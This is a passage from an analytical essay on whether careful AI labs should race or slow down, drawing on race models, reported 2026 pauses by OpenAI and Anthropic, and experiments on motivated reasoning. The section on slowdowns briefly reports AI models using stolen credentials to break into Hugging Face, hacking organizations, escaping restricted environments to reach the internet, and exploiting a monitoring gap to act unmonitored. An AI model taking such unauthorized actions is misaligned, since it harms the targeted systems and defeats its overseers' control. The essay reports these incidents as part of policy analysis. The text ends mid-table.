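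In the same model, firms have a selfish reason to want common rules, because a limit on everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest without trying to crush smaller competitors.

When the market has more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains that if a catastrophe happens, "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway", so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a large enough advantage for the winner can keep players racing however big the shared disaster would be. An executive could therefore fully believe a public warning about AI and still build it.

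Gan finds that more competitors mean more danger, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan's model gives each new lab its own compute, whereas theirs divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

These results weaken the case for starting a new frontier company in the name of safety. Amodei claims that a well-behaved company can lower the total risk, but this requires its care and influence to outweigh the harm of adding another competitor, and the identical labs in Gan's model have no such influence. The other model gives some support for a cautious entrant, since a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. But it is not clear that a company that has to keep up with the leaders to stay in business would put safety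 before speed.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their development speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*. Catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means moving along with the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*.

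The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start tied at the threshold can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Between those limits, joint racing and a joint slowdown are both equilibria, as in Grace's game with a 50% chance of ruin.

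Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival is still racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start. If the rival had slowed down too, the same formulas give about 0.370. Trying to slow down therefore lowers the leader's earnings by about 1.5% if the rival keeps racing and raises them by about 7% if the rival joins, so it is worth trying if the chance of the rival joining is above roughly 17%. These parameters are illustrative, but they show that a leader can need considerable confidence that rivals won't follow to justify refusing to slow down.

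In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes slowing down more attractive to firms, whereas the "better us" argument implies that it gives a careful company more reason to resist falling behind. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Slowing down would be easier still if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

Joint pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can race secretly until then and build a lead that the firm can't quickly reverse. In the middle range, joint pacing may survive only if firms learn of each other's progress soon enough. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but in their model teams choose a safety level only once, so a leader can use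 knowledge of a rival's position only to judge how far it can cut safety and still win. When firms can respond over time, they can also use information to catch cheating.

### Developers that differ in care

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to testing the "better us" argument because its model lets developers differ in how seriously they take safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, while a government or another outsider can change the price of compute. When the developers are identical, raising the price for all of them makes disaster less likely only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does. A price rise for every developer can therefore do harm if it makes safety work too expensive.

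A big enough subsidy for one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because once its rivals can no longer compete, it can concentrate on safety. This is an argument for a large lead, but it applies to any developer that would suffer from a disaster, careful or not. It also assumes that the developer doesn't value faster progress for its own sake.

With smaller subsidies, the results are less favorable to the careful company. In one set of calculations, two developers differ only in that one correctly judges how hard safety is and the other underestimates it. If the mistaken developer is badly wrong, helping the accurate one is safer than helping its rival equally. But helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes disaster more likely. Even the result for a badly mistaken rival holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster, not if every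 developer can.

Jensen and colleagues also modeled another kind of carefulness, where one developer expects a disaster to hurt it more. In many cases it was better to help the less careful developer. A careful developer cuts few corners even when it is behind, but a careless one cuts many, so relieving the pressure on the careless one can do more good. By the same logic, a rule that set the careful company back somewhat might do little harm, provided it didn't put more pressure on its rivals. This inference is indirect, since slowing a company down is not simply the reverse of subsidizing it. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers rather than proving them.

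These models omit much else that matters to the argument. Gan leaves out foreign rivals and the income labs earn from customers during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a careful firm can't improve safety for everyone by sharing its research.

A more important omission is a company that misjudges its own carefulness or its rivals'. Jensen and colleagues do include a mistaken developer, but it misjudges how hard safety is, and in their example the careful developer gets this right. A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests how much misjudging carefulness could matter. Suppose that two teams want only to avoid disaster and don't mind who wins, and that one is again ahead by 0.3. If each judges the other correctly, the leader can choose complete safety and the follower will let it win. Now suppose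 that the follower wrongly believes the leader's AI to be half as safe as it is. It will try to overtake even a very careful leader because it thinks this makes the world safer. Each team then cuts its safety level in response to the other until the leader is down to 0.6, where the follower sees nothing to gain by overtaking. The follower's mistake alone has raised the chance of disaster from zero to 40%.

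## What happened when developers slowed down

In late July 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for a slowdown. They acknowledged that no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Yet by the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused part of their training without an agreement that others would do the same. Those pauses, the later ones and several decisions to withhold a model are the closest thing to a test of the claim that when a careful company slows down, it lets others take the lead.

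### How far ahead the leaders are

A six-week delay matters much more if the nearest rival is a month behind than if it is a year behind. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months and the gap between them and Chinese companies at six to twelve months, but he has a stake in the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier. Many of those models are Chinese, so this approximates the gap with Chinese companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the open-weight lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. If four months is right, a six-month halt in the United States alone could end the American lead.

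The gaps between the American companies' released models are small. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) gives their scores on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one number. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, had about 57. OpenAI therefore gained about five points in ten or eleven weeks, and at that rate it would take a little over six weeks to gain the three points by which it trailed Anthropic.

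This conversion is crude because points near the top of a scale may be harder to gain than points lower down. The index also leaves out the companies' unreleased models. Employees told Axios that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic outperform any released model in mathematics, science and AI research, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### Holding back a finished model

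In the oldest cases, developers slowed the release of models rather than their training. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, attributes the decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei led the researchers who had built the model.

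Anthropic made a similar choice in 2022, when it had a working version of Claude but used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Of all the cases, this is the one where holding back most plausibly left a developer at a lasting disadvantage, because OpenAI's product became the one that most people had heard of. Still, Anthropic gave up only a chance to be first with a consumer chatbot and kept its place among the leading developers. Its restraint didn't lead anyone else to wait, and could hardly have done so, since Anthropic explained the decision publicly only after ChatGPT was out.

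A much shorter delay followed in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. He gave them time to test it, although rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that after almost a week the team found the model less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful, though it did the company no obvious harm.

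In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find thousands of unfixed security flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release and offered it to about forty companies through a restricted programme. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group got access through a contractor on the day of the announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic was still ahead after restricting its best model for two months. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 came first on all the main benchmarks, and for a short time no other company offered the public a better model.

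A likely reason is that a company that restricts a model's release loses sales, but its own researchers can still use the model and learn from it. A withheld model can also add to the company's reputation. For example, Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with help from a research version of Claude. Withheld releases are therefore weak evidence of how much slowing down development itself would hurt a company.

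### A suspension that Anthropic did not choose

Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market on 12 June, three days after releasing it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls, so this wasn't voluntary restraint. The suspension lasted about 18 days, but nobody knew its length at the start. On the seventh day, thezvi estimated in *AI #173* that the chance of it ending by 1 July was a little under 50%.

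Losing its best product without warning is a harsher test for a company than a planned pause. Some users reportedly turned to Chinese open models, as the "better us" argument predicts. The reports don't establish how many customers left or whether they came back, and by November a later Fable model had the top score on Artificial Analysis's index.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, was not free to take full advantage either. According to Fortune, officials judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to be about as capable, so the government made the company postpone its general release and divide access to it into restricted tiers. The episode was therefore more like a clumsy common rule for American companies, which did not cover Chinese developers, than like one company slowing down alone.

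### OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and shifted resources towards safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Brockman also said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

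OpenAI kept releasing models. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by 11 September use was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had not obviously fallen behind its competitors, but the August pause affected models still in training, so any disadvantage would only appear later.

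The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before training resumed.

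Outsiders could check only part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported finding a flaw in an earlier review that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

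On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. A rival that decided in mid-October to match the pause would have done so after it had ended. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay in learning what a competitor is doing can make a joint slowdown collapse.

The effect of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to measure. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back the model, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI still sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

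Meanwhile, the September model was OpenAI's best product. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis's index, at a lower initial price, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on some coding tests, as Mynavi News reports. This is the clearest case of a developer falling behind, but OpenAI soon recovered much of the lost ground. GPT-6.2 Astra scored two points higher than Carbon on the index and cost $4.00 per task, compared with $6.24 for the September model. By OpenAI's own figures, it also beat Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors had not lost confidence in it.

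Google and Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI in those weeks. To use the "better us than them" argument against such a delay, OpenAI would have to show that those two companies are less careful than it is, not just that it fell behind them.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also slowed down during the summer, but disclosed this only around the end of August. KTVU reported that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude hacked into three organizations. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests of them. For several weeks, it also stopped training them in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, while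 some high-risk environments remained off until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitoring.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because it affects pre-training, the initial stage when a model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei says the delay freed staff for security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in internal systems. Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s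 internal safety efforts*.

Anthropic's measure is milder. It waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve its successors. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, though Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If progress in general has sped up as much, losing six weeks now is equivalent to losing about twelve weeks at last year's speed. But at that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks, which it has not done, it would make nearly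 1.8 times as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in the whole of the previous year.

It is too early to say whether Anthropic will lose its lead because of this delay, since pre-training will not begin until January at the earliest. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November and a version of Sol for everyday conversation on 23 November. Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was announced, according to WPXI, but they had been recovering from a fall below their issue price, and Anthropic announced a discovery about cryptography on the same day, as Business Standard reports.

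### How much these cases can settle

All the delays in 2026 were short compared with a lead of a few months. The last column of this table assumes a lead of three months:

| Voluntary delay | What stopped | Length | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 15% |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 12% |
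| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one flagship model | 50 days until its successor | 55% |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of one model | At least 6 weeks | At least 46% |

Anthropic's summer pause is missing because "several weeks" is too vague to convert to a percentage. The percentages probably overstate the loss, since the company continued other work in every case. The cases count against the idea that any slowdown makes a careful company lose its place at the frontier, but they can't show what would happen if one stopped for six months or a year. In Gan's model, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, a far longer delay than any real developer has tried.

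These cases also have no comparison group. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it might have led the index all autumn, or it might have lost customers when the model exceeded its instructions. New models arrive at irregular intervals, so one company often overtakes another even when nobody is pausing. Gemini 4 Carbon might have beaten GPT-6.1 Astra too. The delays that did happen were probably less harmful to the companies than most would be, because a company that expects a delay to be ruinous will avoid it.

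Most of what is known about what developers lost by slowing down comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. Both claims may be true, but neither includes an estimate that outsiders could check.

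OpenAI has published a series of perplexity results in which a slowdown would, in principle, appear as a flatter stretch. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and OpenAI proposes using it as part of the basis for common limits. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that the numbers come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties can't verify them.

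### Whether rivals copied the restraint

Even if a company falls somewhat behind by slowing down, it could make the world safer by persuading rivals to do the same. So far, rivals have been more willing to copy promises of outside scrutiny than delays.

The best example is Anthropic's promise in September to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei reports that Anthropic has since begun working with them, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed that month, advocates similar steps across the industry. This happened within weeks and is roughly what Amodei means by a race to the top.

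It is less clear that Anthropic's example was the cause. Both companies had just disclosed embarrassing incidents, and politicians were pressing them for assurances. METR and Redwood Research had also piloted a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, while Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment only in October, so OpenAI was not simply following. OpenAI also now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe enough, before a major reinforcement-learning run, and Altman hopes that other labs will build on the idea, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. If they do, that will support the theory of a race to the top, but not the claim that one particular company has to lead it.

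OpenAI and Anthropic would probably each have paused that summer without the other's example, because each was responding to its own incidents in July. OpenAI announced its pause in August, and about two weeks later Anthropic became the second leading lab to reveal one (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's announcement may have influenced Anthropic's decision to publicize its pause more than its decision to pause.

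There is no clear case of a rival copying a delay. Deutscher reports that OpenAI had taken "a similar step" to Anthropic's postponement of pre-training, but Business Standard describes only OpenAI's September pause, which ended two months before Anthropic's announcement. In early December, Anthropic's 14-day wait was only days old, and no other company was trying it. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, and it released Gemini 4 Carbon in the same autumn that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

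Altman tried to arrange a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with rival labs, and he discussed it at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui reports that agreement might be hard to reach. The delays that followed in the autumn were still each company's own decision.

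## Experiments on self-serving belief and on the excuse that someone else would do it

A leader who says that slowing down would let someone worse take the lead may have weighed the evidence fairly, or may have settled on the answer that suits the company. Observers can rarely tell which from the leader's career, because people choose their employers and may have held the belief before they joined. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to sides with different interests. If the two groups then read the same file and disagree about it, the assigned sides caused the disagreement.

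### How a wish gets into an argument

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and proposed a mechanism to explain how wishes affect beliefs and why that effect is limited. She argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification "that would persuade a dispassionate observer" and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But their wish biases the search towards supporting facts and rules. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

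A 1959 experiment illustrates the limits of self-persuasion. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got students to describe a boring task as enjoyable and intriguing. These students later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while students who had not described it that way rated it −0.45. The first group had come to like the task slightly, but much less than they had claimed. In another experiment that Kunda reviews, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech came to oppose it less, but they still opposed it.

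On this account, wishes influence beliefs most where the evidence is ambiguous. David Dunning and colleagues found that people rate themselves above average more readily on vague traits than on clear ones, and less readily when they have to use a fixed definition. Sensitivity is a vague trait because people can define it by whatever they are good at. A developer's carefulness is at least as vague. One company could measure it by the size of its safety team, another by how gradually it releases models and a third by how much safety research it publishes, and each could come first by its own measure. This is one way several rivals could each honestly believe that they are the careful one. It is also a reason to fix the measure before comparing the companies.

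In work from 1960, William McGuire persuaded people that certain events were likely, and they came to see those events as more desirable, presumably because they wanted the future to be pleasant. Someone who becomes convinced that others will build powerful AI anyway may therefore begin to think better of the technology.

By 1990 most researchers thought that people change their attitudes to fit their behaviour only after freely choosing to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because such a choice threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. A founder whose company builds what he himself calls a dangerous technology is in roughly that position. Later evidence has weakened the claim that choice matters. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a standard experiment on this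 effect in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position, but those who had a choice about writing it moved no further than those who had none. Kunda had relied on the importance of choice to rule out simpler explanations. Arguing for a position may be enough to shift a person's view, whether or not their self-image is at stake.

### Harder tests for unwelcome news

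In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people demand before they accept a conclusion. In one experiment, participants judged another student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to a description quoted by Decision Science News, participants who liked the student kept looking for something that would let them say something nice, while those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day".

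In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez had students test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The test strip was plain paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant good health, while others believed it meant a deficiency. The second group took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again.

Each step people took in these experiments was reasonable on its own, such as repeating a worrying medical test. They were biased because they kept looking only when they disliked the answer. An outsider who checked only the quality of a company's objections to a safety bill would miss this kind of bias. To detect it, the outsider would have to compare those objections with how the same company had treated bills it liked.

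### One case file, read from two sides

The clearest experiments on taking sides use a mock lawsuit. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, reported the best-known version, and David Autor describes its design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Two players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has the same pages. Before they bargain, each estimates what the judge awarded and what a neutral person would consider fair. An estimate of the award within $5,000 of the actual amount earns a $1 bonus.

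The players then have 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case is worth $1 in cash, and each five-minute round without agreement costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agree, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applies.

The researchers varied only when players learned their side. Some knew whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the file, while others read it and made both estimates first. By the time they bargained, everyone had the same facts and the same incentives. Yet 28% of the pairs who had known their side while reading failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. People who had read the file without a side mostly kept their fair estimate once they had an incentive to change it. The hypothesis, in Autor's words, was that it is "easier to process information in a biased way" than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

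If that is right, it matters when a company leader first studied the question of an AI race. A view that the leader formed and wrote down as an academic or junior researcher is better evidence than the same view first expressed as chief executive of a company in the race.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students who played for points towards their course grades. They asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining:

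| | No list of weaknesses | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 of 26 (35%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 could have been chance. The researchers had earlier tried warning people about the bias, but this had no effect. People who had heard the warning expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. This is a reason not to give leaders much credit for saying they know about the pressure of money, as Amodei did when he called the sums at stake a "trap". A written list of the weaknesses in a company's own case against a bill would be more reassuring.

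The direction of these effects is plausible, but their size is uncertain and may be smaller than the early results suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers under tighter control. As before, fewer pairs settled when they had known their side from the start, but the difference was much smaller. When Hippel and Hoeppner combined the new data with the old in a Bayesian analysis, which weighs rival hypotheses by how well they predict the data, the hypothesis of no effect received most of the support. They still call the replication successful because the difference was in the same direction and the players' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments explained the whole drop in settlements.

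Experienced negotiators with real money at stake seem to behave similarly. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where pay in comparable districts served as a standard of fairness. When researchers asked each side which districts were comparable to its own, both chose districts that favoured their own interests. Autor cautions that this was not an experiment and that the answers may have been strategic. Still, an AI developer makes a similar choice when it compares itself with its most reckless rival instead of its likely replacement.

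### Auditors, agents and debaters

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested professional auditors, whose position is closer to that of chief executives than that of students in mock lawsuits. The 139 participants came from one of the four big American accounting firms, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which a company had proposed a doubtful accounting treatment. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved 29% of its proposals, compared with 21% among those assigned to the investor, a difference of about one proposal in twelve.

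That effect is modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed a bias in the same direction that was not statistically significant. But the circumstances should have made the auditors careful. Nobody was paying them to favour the client, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several were worried about how its fate would reflect on them. More experienced auditors were no less biased than newer ones.

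Moore and colleagues then tested whether people believe what they say for a client. They recruited 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents publicly estimated the company's value, then gave a private estimate that only the experimenter saw. They earned $3 if the private estimate came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Agents who had knowingly exaggerated in public should have stopped in private, where exaggerating could only lose them the reward. The private estimates were still biased, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own assessments.

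So if an AI executive's private messages match his public statements, that would suggest he is sincere, but his role may still have shaped what he believes.

Advocacy has similar effects even on people who know they did not choose their side. *Self-Persuasion* (Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where chance decides which side of a motion each team argues. The debaters' factual beliefs, attitudes and confidence in their position all moved towards the side they had drawn, even though debaters practise arguing both sides and the researchers rewarded accurate answers. The shift came before the debate, while the debaters were preparing to persuade others.

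*More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling lawsuits, describes an experiment in which Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students to one party in a moot court, or practice appeal. The students came to judge both the evidence and the moral value of their arguments as strongly favouring that party. The article adds that psychological experts give criminal defendants higher risk scores when they believe they were hired by the prosecution rather than the defence.

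*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants were assigned sides in a dispute but gave their own verdicts. They believed that a judge had already decided the case and that they would help draft the opinion. Their verdicts tended to favour their assigned side, and their interpretations of the evidence shifted to match. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, in which people's opinions on separate points move into line with the conclusion they are approaching. The "better us" argument against a rule depends on six premises, most of them independent of one another. For example, the chance that a rival would pause has little to do with how well a bill is drafted. If a company's leader finds that all six favour the company, a coherence shift is one possible reason.

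### The replacement excuse in the laboratory

The replacement excuse is that a harmful act is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested it with real mice in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In the basic version, each participant chose alone whether to take money and have a mouse killed, or forgo the money and save it. In the main version, eight people decided at the same time, and eight mice died if even one person chose the money. A refusal therefore mattered only if the other seven refused too. Significantly more people chose the money in groups than alone, and the difference was largely explained by their beliefs about whether they were pivotal, meaning that their own choice would change the outcome.

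The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the harm was to a charity instead of a mouse. The effect grew when people repeated the experiment. This is a little worrying because the same few AI companies face the same choice with every new model.

An invented figure can separate the harm done by the excuse from the harm done by the rule. If 40% of people would take the money when deciding alone, an average of 3.2 out of eight mice would die. If the same people decided in groups of eight and nobody changed their mind, all eight mice would survive only if all eight people refused. The probability of that is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so an average of 7.9 mice would die. If the excuse raised the share taking the money to 50%, the average would rise only to about 7.97. Nearly all of the extra deaths therefore come from the rule, which lets one person decide for everyone. Changing it would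 save more than half of the mice, while persuading a few more people to refuse would save hardly any. As far as AI development resembles this game, the same reasoning favours a common rule over appeals to the conscience of individual companies.

The resemblance is only partial, because in these groups the excuse was usually true. If each of the other seven people had the same invented 40% chance of taking the money, one person's refusal would save the mice less than 3% of the time (0.6⁷). Glover would accept that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference. Taking the money at those odds may be callous, but people could do it without deceiving themselves. They would be deceiving themselves if they exaggerated how likely others were to take the money. Falk and colleagues also asked uninvolved observers for estimates, to check that the participants' beliefs were more than excuses.

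A frontier developer also has more influence than one participant in a group of eight, since its withdrawal would probably slow the field somewhat. But nobody in the mouse experiment could claim to kill more humanely than the next person. The "better us" argument includes a claim of that kind, so the experiment tests only its first premise.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2017) studied when people act on the excuse that someone else would do it. The excuse is often available in business, where a competitor can take a profitable deal that a more scrupulous person has refused. Participants behaved more selfishly when someone else could take their place, but only if no social norm already classed the selfish act as immoral.

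This seems hard to reconcile with the mouse experiment, because killing an animal for a small amount of money looks like something a norm would forbid. Perhaps the participants didn't agree that it was forbidden, since laboratories routinely kill mice they no longer need. It may also matter that the groups of eight chose simultaneously, so nobody could see anyone else refuse.

If Bartling and Özdemir are right, how well the excuse works in AI depends on what people in the field consider shameful. A chemist who joined a nerve gas programme today could hardly defend himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. There is no comparable agreement that it is wrong to train a more capable model before anyone knows how to control it, and people in the industry are unlikely to meet much disapproval from colleagues for doing so. In the experiments, the excuse had an effect when this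 kind of agreement was missing. A law or an industry-wide pledge might therefore do good beyond its direct requirements by helping to create a norm. A leader who keeps telling the public that someone else would build it anyway may make such a norm less likely.

### Honest readers who look biased

People can reject unwelcome evidence simply because it conflicts with their prior beliefs. Kunda notes that critics in the 1970s argued this could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) make the same objection to many modern studies in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In a typical study, researchers show the same evidence to people from two political camps and attribute the difference in their verdicts to motive. But the camps also held different beliefs beforehand, and it is reasonable to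 be more suspicious of a surprising claim.

The following example shows how far this can go. An executive is 90% sure that a rival would go on racing even if her company paused. She has a memo from an analyst who, as far as she knows, is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a guesser who might as well toss a coin. If the memo predicts that the rival would pause too, the rules of probability require her to trust the analyst less than before:

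| | Before the memo | Memo predicts that the rival would pause | Memo predicts that the rival would race |
|---|---|---|---|
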